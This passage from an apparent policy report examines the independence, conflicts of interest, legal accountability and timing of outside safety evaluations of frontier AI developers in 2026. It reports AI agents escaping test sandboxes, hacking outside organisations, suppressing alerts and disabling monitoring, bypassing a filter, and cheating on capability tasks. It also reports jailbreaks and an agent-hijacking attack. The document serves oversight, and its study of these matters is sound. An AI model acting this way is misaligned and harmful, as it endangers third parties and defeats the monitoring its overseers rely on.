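METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, the most obvious source of influence, and that it cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Nearly all of its income comes from donations, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. CNBC (2026) compared this with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the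 commitments may cover several years, but METR is clearly better able to withstand losing a developer's goodwill than it was two years ago. It still depends on developers for access and for large amounts of free computing.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects to where the donations come from. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, many of them connected with effective altruism, a movement that directs much of its giving to reducing the dangers of AI. These charities support evaluators that call themselves independent. He asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies used a charity to fund the groups that inspect those companies.

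METR's ban on donations covers developers' employees but not their investors, so it doesn't resolve this objection. The direction of any bias is hard to predict, however, because a donor with shares in a developer might prefer a reassuring report, while one who fears human extinction might prefer an alarming one. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, which is some evidence that they weren't simply confirming what they or their donors already believed. Publishing major donors' stakes in AI companies would let readers judge the risk of bias.

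AISI, which METR lists among its supporters, planned to have METR review the accident in its cyber tests. METR may well be the most competent body for that job, but the review should mention AISI's funding of METR on its first page.

Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has the strongest financial tie. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work, according to CNBC. Anthropic said it did this because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. NPR reported that Accenture also has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't address the possible conflict. Gujarat's pollution auditors reported false readings under a system in which, as here, the company under review chose and paid its reviewer. That doesn't show Faculty will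 do the same, but readers have more reason for caution here than with METR's donors.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund them independently. The paper overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rest entirely on tests run by the companies or by vendors they select, since METR and AISI have both done work that developers neither pay for nor control.

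### Staff who change sides

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of people. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has explained that METR needs staff who follow frontier safety research closely, so it competes directly with developers for them. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) describes economists and philosophers also leaving universities for AI developers, where an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times a typical professor's salary. An evaluator who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if nobody there mentions a job.

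AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, handles conflicts of interest poorly. On its checklist, evaluators answer whether anyone working on an evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that an evaluator can truthfully answer no even if they left the company last month, have just finished consulting for it or are considering a job offer from it. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

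He gives three cases:

- One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. His former job doesn't appear in that report's checklist.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the document that accompanied its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

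These cases show that the checklist omits some conflicts of interest, but not that anyone softened a finding. For the job talks, Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures, so METR evidently told readers about a conflict that the checklist doesn't list. AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which a conscientious evaluator could read as covering all three cases, but the evaluator decides which conflicts are relevant.

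Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1's rule on control, which bars the developer under review from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't rule out the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. For OpenAI, the more practical worry may be confidentiality, since a company its rival invested in is now working with its internal models.

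He also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and that it allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. People involved in the Forum had answered his earlier article by referring him to AEF-1, which proved to be a weak answer. METR's own policy is better. METR tells staff to write down every potential conflict and ask whether publishing the details would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". It says that it mitigates conflicts where it can and discloses the rest. But METR applies the test to itself, and a person who believes in a colleague's integrity may misjudge how a stranger would react.

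AEF-1 would fix much of this if it asked evaluators about work for any developer in the past four years and banned them from job talks with a company while they assess it. Someone other than the evaluators should probably write these additions. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, which OpenAI has just admitted as an assessor. In medicine, journal editors wrote the conflict rules that researchers must follow when they submit papers.

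### The next invitation

Evaluators who take no money from developers still want developers to invite them back. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. Twelve involved a partnership with the developer, including every report on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR produced the other three without the developer's involvement, and they all cover models with freely downloadable weights from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

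METR has been unusually frank about the effect of this dependence. It wrote that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the Frontier Risk Report, for instance by making METR slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out a claim it can't defend is ordinary good practice, but avoiding comparisons hurts the public more, because a customer or an official choosing between developers needs to know which has the weaker safeguards.

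There is also good evidence that evaluators are not simply captured by the companies they review. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that a staff survey Anthropic relied on had several flaws, including too small a sample. Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions for this review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Three months after METR published its criticism, Anthropic gave it far deeper access. This is stronger evidence than a general suspicion that evaluators are afraid to offend companies, though one company's tolerance over a few months doesn't prove that criticism is always safe.

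Developers can also influence a review through their own staff. According to CNBC, two of the three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the dismissed employees reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If such fear cut the reviewers' detection rate in the worked example from 80 to 50 per cent, the chance of a fault after a clean, complete report would rise from 7.9 to 17.6 per cent. Readers could not learn of this problem from a redaction notice, because reviewers cannot list information they never received.

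Some of the information that readers need about an evaluator may be confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that assigns information about funding and relationships with developers to six levels, from public to restricted within METR. An evaluator has to keep some negotiations private, but it could publish a yearly list of the assessments it sought and the developers that refused. Readers could then see whether the evaluator receives fewer invitations after a critical report.

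### Being trusted and deserving trust

Opinion surveys measure only whether people trust a reviewer. In August 2024, about six in ten of the 5,410 American adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and about as many lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults in April and May 2025, about seven in ten said independent experts should test AI systems for safety.

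Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and neither included questions about a particular evaluator or a redacted report. They suggest that a developer has much to gain from calling its reviewer independent. The claim of independence therefore needs checking, since the public's preference for independent experts would benefit a captured evaluator as much as an honest one.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues asked about 300 people how much they would trust AI in various situations and how willing they would be to use it. A label certifying that the system had passed an audit increased both, especially where the stakes were high. The participants were judging imagined uses and saw only the label, not an audit, so a label from a careless auditor would presumably have raised their trust just as much.

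Specialists seem to behave somewhat similarly. thezvi reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic persuaded many readers to expect faster progress, although they couldn't see most of the best evidence. They had better grounds than the people who saw a label, because METR has a public record and had described what was missing. Their confidence will be justified if Anthropic's later models score in line with the estimate.

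A better experiment would give readers several versions of the same report: one complete, one shortened without notice, one with announced redactions, and one with a disclosed conflict of interest. Researchers could then see whether trust falls most for the least reliable versions. Readers may trust an evaluator less if it admits to discussing a job with a developer, or to wanting to stay on good terms with that developer, than if it has the same ties and says nothing. Requiring every evaluator to answer the same detailed questions would remove the advantage of staying silent, because readers would know that a blank answer was a refusal.

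## Who is held to account for what a review finds

A review can convince its readers without changing anything. To be held to account, the company must also explain itself to someone who can question its answers and impose consequences. OpenAI's August report explained much about the Hugging Face attack, but readers could not make the company answer further questions or penalise it for a bad answer. The assessors embedded at OpenAI can question it, but their only sanction is to publish their opinion of its answers.

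An adverse finding can reach someone with more power by several routes, and it can stop on each of them.

| Route | What it can impose | Where a finding can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Company management | A fix, a halted test, a delayed release | With an executive who has a deadline to meet |
| Board safety committee | Instructions to management | With directors who accept management's account in private |
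| Regulator | Demands for documents, civil penalties | At the limits of the agency's legal powers, or of its political support |
| Court | Orders to change, penalties, surrender of profits | In a dismissal, or in a settlement before the evidence becomes public |
| Legislature | Hearings, subpoenas, new laws | With a majority that does not want to act |
| Press | Damage to reputation, loss of staff and customers | With sources who are afraid to talk |

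### The path of one warning

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees reportedly told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This is a third-hand allegation, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes from a letter by twenty House Democrats that cites The New York Times. But OpenAI has since admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

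On this account, the warning stopped with management. A board committee exists partly to catch such cases. California has an interest in whether OpenAI's committee works, because Attorney General Rob Bonta signed a binding agreement with the company when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. However, directors get most of their information from executives, so an employee whose managers have dismissed a concern has to bypass them to reach the board.

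On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and other members of Congress demanded more information from OpenAI, complaining that it had not released the relevant logs, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to its conference talk, its own reports and the investigation by METR and Redwood. Casar and his colleagues later objected that the reply did not mention the two employees' warnings. METR's report could not make up for that omission, even though OpenAI had cited the investigation in response to questions about its conduct, because METR's agreement with OpenAI kept it from assessing the company's safeguards.

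The lawmakers wrote again on 29 October, with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November. A letter can't compel an answer, and Casar's party was in the minority. In August, The Next Web had counted two Senate letters and three House letters about the summer's events, but no hearings or subpoenas. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so their committee chairs will be able to demand documents that OpenAI has so far been free to withhold.

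Journalists brought the warning to the public. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that reporters and outspoken staff can hold developers to account faster than governments can, because companies fear losing the people they need. This is plausible in a field where a few hundred researchers are very hard to replace. But the penalty has little to do with how serious the finding is. A minor scandal that is easy to describe may hurt a company more than a grave fault in a monitoring system. Reporters also depend on employees willing to talk, and from October those at OpenAI had more reason to keep quiet.

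### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three employees, whom the press soon identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's inquiry.

The dismissals resulted from a search for a leak. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Later that month OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who co-wrote METR's report. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and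 dismissed them, according to a Wall Street Journal reconstruction that Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it wrote that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

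Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI gave them a different reason in person. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only orally, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as adding that "talking to METR was my job". In a post quoted by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

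Both men suspect a further motive. Korbak believes he lost his job because he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang says OpenAI told her it dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

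Both sides now agree that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but the company says this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also says it had no problem with Wang's access in itself, which leaves it unclear what she did wrong. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI has alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details. All three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. They feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR, but the company signed METR as an embedded assessor in November.

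None of this proves either account. A company can reasonably dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, even if their job is safety, and it may have legal reasons not to describe what they did. Because the messages disappeared, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them as evidence. But when a company dismisses the person it appointed to deal with an evaluator, apparently without a written reason, other employees have to guess which conversations are safe to have. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* argues that OpenAI can undo the damage only with evidence that safety advocacy had nothing to do with the dismissals.

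The researchers themselves made a more modest request, that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic had a rule of this kind by October, when it announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access". It told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which it considered likely to leak. This protects the secret OpenAI was worried about and lets engineers know before a conversation what they must leave out. OpenAI's November terms instead restrict discussion by default, since Apollo's assessors may discuss their work only with approved employees.

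### Who the whistleblower laws protect

In August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, what the company had changed in its employee agreements so that staff could take concerns to federal regulators without penalty (Press Herald, 2024). Employees had warned the month before that OpenAI rushed its safety tests.

California's SB 53 now protects some of these employees, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not forbid them to report, or punish them for reporting, a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. They are protected even if they are wrong, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger or violation.

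The law also lets an employee take the report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and inform their officers and directors of the reports at least once a quarter. The quarterly duty lets the board reconsider a concern that an executive has dismissed.

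If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard would be difficult to meet with a vague reference to trust. The hard part for the employee is showing that the report was protected.

The October dismissals expose a gap in SB 53, whose list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak because of how he spoke to METR, the law would not clearly protect him, even though the company had assigned him to speak to the evaluator. His complaints to colleagues and managers about METR's limited access are more likely to be protected, as is Balesni's discussion of monitoring with a board member and a senior executive. But Korbak and Balesni would both still have to show that they had described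 a specific danger or a violation. A general warning that future models may become harder to monitor might not qualify, whereas a report that a named model was running unmonitored probably would.

California's older whistleblower law covers more employees, but it protects only reports of suspected violations of law made to public bodies or people inside the company, so it also leaves out reports to private evaluators. The legislature could close this gap by protecting reports to evaluators who work at the developer under contract. This would not permit leaks to the press, since the evaluator would still have to keep the information confidential.

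Evaluators have much less protection. SB 53's employment rules do not cover them because they don't work for the developer. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives them some protection. It lets anyone, including a contractor, disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability under trade-secret law, provided the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A METR researcher who found evidence of a crime could therefore take it to a prosecutor. But she could not publish it, and the Act does not stop the developer from ending METR's access in response. If she found dangerous conduct that broke no law, she would have to rely on what METR's contract allows.

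### California's lawsuit

Public authorities can avoid some of these limits because they can act without a company's invitation. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its four assessors, Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also alleges that its testing created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. OpenAI has not been found liable.

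The most important new fact is Bonta's report in the complaint that agents escaped OpenAI's control more than 80 times during testing, a figure the company itself gave his office. KPBS notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. METR's investigation had covered a single attack, so it could not have produced this count. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without a definition of losing control, a reader can't tell how many were serious.

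Most of the rest is still allegation. Bonta accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up and of stonewalling his investigation. His office served a subpoena, in September according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and in October according to IBTimes UK, and says the company still has not answered detailed questions. OpenAI replied that it has engaged constructively with his office and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified. It has a point that other developers share the problem, since Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. But that does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

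The nuisance claim will probably depend on the value of the tests. California argues that unsafe tests expose so many companies, public bodies and people online to harm that their benefit to society cannot justify them. OpenAI can reply that someone has to measure a model's hacking skill before criminals discover it. The state's best answer is that it objects to the insecure sandbox and weak monitoring, not to the measurement.

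Both claims rest on general laws older than SB 53, so the state did not have to show that anyone had died or that OpenAI had missed a reporting deadline. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Counting 80 incidents once each would come to $200,000 per defendant, but counting every misleading statement or every customer who relied on one could produce a far larger sum. He also wants a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The order to change its practices would matter most, because OpenAI would have to answer to a judge for carrying it out.

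### The federal probe and the Australian inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry for unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. It opened the investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for marketing material and for documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. An unnamed source told Axios that the agency also planned to seek testimony from the companies' top executives.

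The public has so far learned almost nothing from the investigation about the incidents themselves. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FTC confirmed the investigation without saying whether it had found any violation. The agency has an advantage over a voluntary review because it chooses which internal records to demand and can compare them with what the company told customers. But it polices unfairness and deception, so it might have much less to act on if a developer ran dangerous tests and described them honestly.

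The FTC may also ask evaluators for evidence. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a blog post relaying CBS News, reports that the FTC planned to request information from METR. An NDA does not ordinarily excuse anyone from complying with a valid legal demand. Material a developer gave METR in confidence could therefore reach an agency with the power to penalise the developer, without METR choosing to share it.

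The Australian inquiry concerns a breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned in August that its agents were responsible and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. If those sites included the portal, OpenAI reported the breach more than two months after it happened.

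The voluntary reviews could not have examined this delay, because METR's agreement excluded other targets and none of OpenAI's November assessors is assigned to check how quickly it warns victims. An inquiry by the affected country can ask who at OpenAI knew in August, what they were still trying to establish, and why they did not send a provisional warning. Some delay may have been reasonable because OpenAI was reviewing a great deal of agent activity at the time, but a health service needs to know early that someone may have seen patients' records, even if the details change later.

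### Whether liability makes people less candid

The strongest argument against these actions is that they punish openness. OpenAI gave California the figure of 80, and Bonta made it central to his case. The complaint also uses the company's October disclosure that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a research report from a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that keeping fewer records and publishing less will make a company harder to sue. Reviewers would then lose the logs and frank internal reports they depend on.

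The early evidence about the effect doesn't settle much. OpenAI kept publishing findings, including those on disabled monitoring, after Bonta's investigation began in September, but it had other reasons to publish, such as the White House Accord and attention from Congress. If the state is right that OpenAI left detailed questions unanswered, fear of liability may explain why. But a company could be just as reluctant because the answers are embarrassing, and in that case the remedy is a subpoena.

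Immunity would also give a company's lawyers a strong reason to route the worst evidence through a review, since nothing the company told a reviewer could be used against it. Companies already take a legal risk by staying silent, because Bonta's case is partly about what OpenAI allegedly failed to tell the public. A company that destroyed records to avoid a lawsuit would probably make its legal position worse.

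Staff have at least as much to fear from their employer as from the courts. Wang said she was worried that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on" because they might be dismissed. Shielding OpenAI from lawsuits would not prevent that. It might even remove a protection, since a wrongful-dismissal case is one of the few ways to make a company justify its decision to a judge.

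The better approach is to protect people who speak honestly and repairs made after an incident, while holding the company responsible for its decisions. Aviation rules restrict the use of witnesses' statements to crash investigators for other purposes, but the findings become public. California's evidence rules already stop a plaintiff from using a later repair, such as a developer's fix to a monitor, to prove that the earlier conduct was negligent. Legislators could also bar employers from punishing honest statements to an authorised reviewer, and reduce penalties for a developer that reports an incident before anyone else finds it. The reduction should not apply when executives had received a specific warning and let the test continue.

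## How much delay each kind of review causes

Outside review delays developers and exposes them to legal risk. Companies that object to the delay usually mean release delay, the time a finished model waits before customers can use it. Three other delays matter at least as much to everyone else. Detection delay is the time a danger exists before anyone recognises it. Disclosure delay is the time from when someone finds the danger until the public or the victims hear about it, and repair delay is the time until someone fixes it.

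A faster review shortens release delay but can lengthen the other delays, because testers may run out of time to find a weakness or check a repair. Release delay also does not apply to a model that a company already uses internally. OpenAI's agents first tried to break out of their environment on 8 May 2026. On 20 July, 73 days later, OpenAI identified them as the likely cause of the Hugging Face attack.

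### Testing before a release

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually complete timetable. SecureBio received the model on Monday 26 October and delivered its first findings that Friday. OpenAI sent updated launch candidates on 6 November, SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio had 15 working days, compared with four days for GPT-6 Astra. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more.

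SecureBio tested several variants of the same checkpoint with different safeguards. When OpenAI switched off the separate filters for dangerous biology, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening (presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders). Earlier models had refused such requests without the filters. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every one. Customers would probably not have noticed the fault, since every variant with full production safeguards refused all of these requests, but the early variant would rarely have refused them if the filters had failed.

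If the updated variant was one of those from 6 November, the repair took about a week. SecureBio could work this fast because it already had the test and knew how an earlier model had scored on it. Evaluators looking for a new kind of danger have to design the test first.

AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak (a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request) in GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testing confirmed this. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), however, AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration worked. Since finding the jailbreak took only six hours, checking the fix would probably have delayed the release by days, not weeks.

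Developers sometimes allow much longer. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before a release. For their 2025 models, OpenAI answered two to three weeks, Google DeepMind three to five, and xAI more than five. These are self-reported maximums, so a typical evaluator had less time. The figures are also little help in judging the quality of the reviews, since xAI didn't name its evaluators and Google DeepMind's could only send questions to the model.

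Some questions would remain unanswered even with a longer review. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under an NDA and published its results on 26 June, the day OpenAI began a limited release. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

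More time might have narrowed that range, but METR worried more about future models. If the next model misbehaves less, it may be safer, or it may have learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR wrote that ordinary testing before release cannot determine which is true, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Testers with plenty of access can also run out of time before a release. In July 2025 the American testing centre, CAISI, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf, and used that access to learn how the system was built. It then attacked the released version and found two flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the CAISI team first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws. After more work the team combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined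 attack succeeded about half the time. Delaying the release until the team had finished would have protected the first customers, but nobody could have known beforehand how long the delay would be.

### What the government's requests cost

GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of a government delaying a release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reported that OpenAI postponed the full launch on 26 June at the US government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI announced the public launch 11 days later, on 7 July. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026), the administration had approved it after further testing and meetings.

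The wait lasted eleven days, well under the 30 that the June executive order allows. The government published no findings, so outsiders can't judge what the public gained from the delay.

Anthropic's customers fared worse, because the export order of 12 June led the company to switch off models they were already using. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Fable 5 followed within days, after Anthropic added safeguards. A company that has built a product on a model loses more when that model disappears for two or three weeks than when a new one is equally late. A predictable review before release would therefore be less disruptive than an emergency ban, provided it made such bans rarer.

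### How long findings take to come out

The times below come from dates given by the evaluators and from news reports. "None known" in the release column means nobody has reported that this kind of review delayed a model's release.

| Review | Release delay | Time to reach findings | Disclosure delay | Repair delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio: GPT-6.2 Astra | At most 22 days, from access to release | 4 days to first findings | 33 days after first findings, 15 after release | About 7 days |
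| US government: GPT-5.6 | 11 days | Not published | No findings published | Not known |
| METR: GPT-5.6 Sol | None known | Not published | None; published on the day of limited release | No repair reported |
| METR: agents at four companies | None known | 4 weeks | 64 days after the assessment period | Not published |
| METR and Redwood: OpenAI's monitoring | None known | 3 weeks | 72 days after the work ended | Complete by 22 October, according to OpenAI |
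| METR: Hugging Face attack | None known | 28 days from agreement to report | 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents | Outside METR's scope |
| METR: Anthropic's research speed | None known | 11 weeks | 7 days after the work ended | No fault to repair |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None announced | 6 weeks planned | No date announced | Not yet known |
| Apollo at OpenAI | None announced | 4 months planned | No date announced | Not yet known |

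The length of a disclosure delay depends little on how much there is to publish. METR took a week to publish after finishing its work at Anthropic, and it produced 91 pages on the Hugging Face attack within 37 days of OpenAI identifying the cause. The public summary of the monitoring review was much shorter but took 72 days.

Some of those 72 days may have given OpenAI time to patch the flaws, which would be a good reason to wait. But neither CNA's account of the review nor OpenAI's comments in it include the dates of the patches. If OpenAI finished them in August, most of the delay did not protect anyone. Reviewers could publish the date the developer reported each repair, even if they described the flaw later, to show whether a delay was justified.

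METR reported quickly on the Hugging Face attack, but a slower report would probably have been more accurate. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the output of their AI analysis agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Taking longer would have delayed the warning to the public, but METR could have published a short provisional report first and a full one after checking more of the evidence.

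Victims need information sooner than general readers do, but OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government about the breach of the country's Medicare portal.

### Reports that outlast their subject

The institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of models' overall capability, and found that a model held first place for a median of about seven weeks. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are nearly as long as that, not counting the time to draft and redact the report. Apollo's four months are about two and a half times the median lead. UA.News reported that Apollo gave no start date.

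Transluce plans to start in early December and finish in mid-January. If publication then took as long as it did for the monitoring review, the report would appear around the end of March, by which time two newer models might have led the index. OpenAI releases models almost as often, with 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model can still be dangerous after a better one is released, and customers may use it for another year, so a report on it remains useful to them. But a buyer or official choosing among the newest models will usually find that the detailed report covers an older one. Assessors can reduce this problem by studying things that change more slowly. If Transluce found in December that one of OpenAI's alignment tests misses some kinds of deception, that would still matter in March, whereas a model's score might not. Apollo's question about whether training rewards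 subversion would also stay relevant as long as OpenAI keeps using similar training.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. For example, a report on a monitoring system could state that its estimate applies only while a certain share of agents use that system. The developer would have to announce any change in these conditions. This is easier than commissioning a new audit every time, but outsiders would still depend on the developer to report changes honestly.

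### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped work in 2026, sometimes for weeks, but published accounts mostly attribute the pauses to accidents and the developers' own tests. In July, OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use for further testing after noticing problems itself. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that staff loved the model and that withdrawing it slowed the company's research.

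The longer halts came after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning meant for deployment in its latest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, so an outsider played a part, though not as a reviewer. METR and Redwood had finished their work on OpenAI's monitoring a week before the announcement. Their findings may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI hasn't credited them.

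A second halt followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Neither news agency attributed the pause to an outside review.

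OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. If GPT-6.2 Astra took its place on 17 November, OpenAI's customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned, which is more than the delay the government's request caused for GPT-5.6.

Anthropic's case is different because outside testing contributed to the delay. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after its models broke into real organisations during badly configured evaluations. OpenAI (2026) similarly reported on 4 August that two of its partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended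 boundaries of a test, partly because of how the tests were set up.

Stopping such evaluations until they were secure was sensible, but the halt also lengthened detection delay, because nobody outside Anthropic was measuring its models' hacking skill in those tests. Evaluators and developers could avoid repeating this by keeping a sealed test environment ready, so that a fault in one set-up would not stop all testing.

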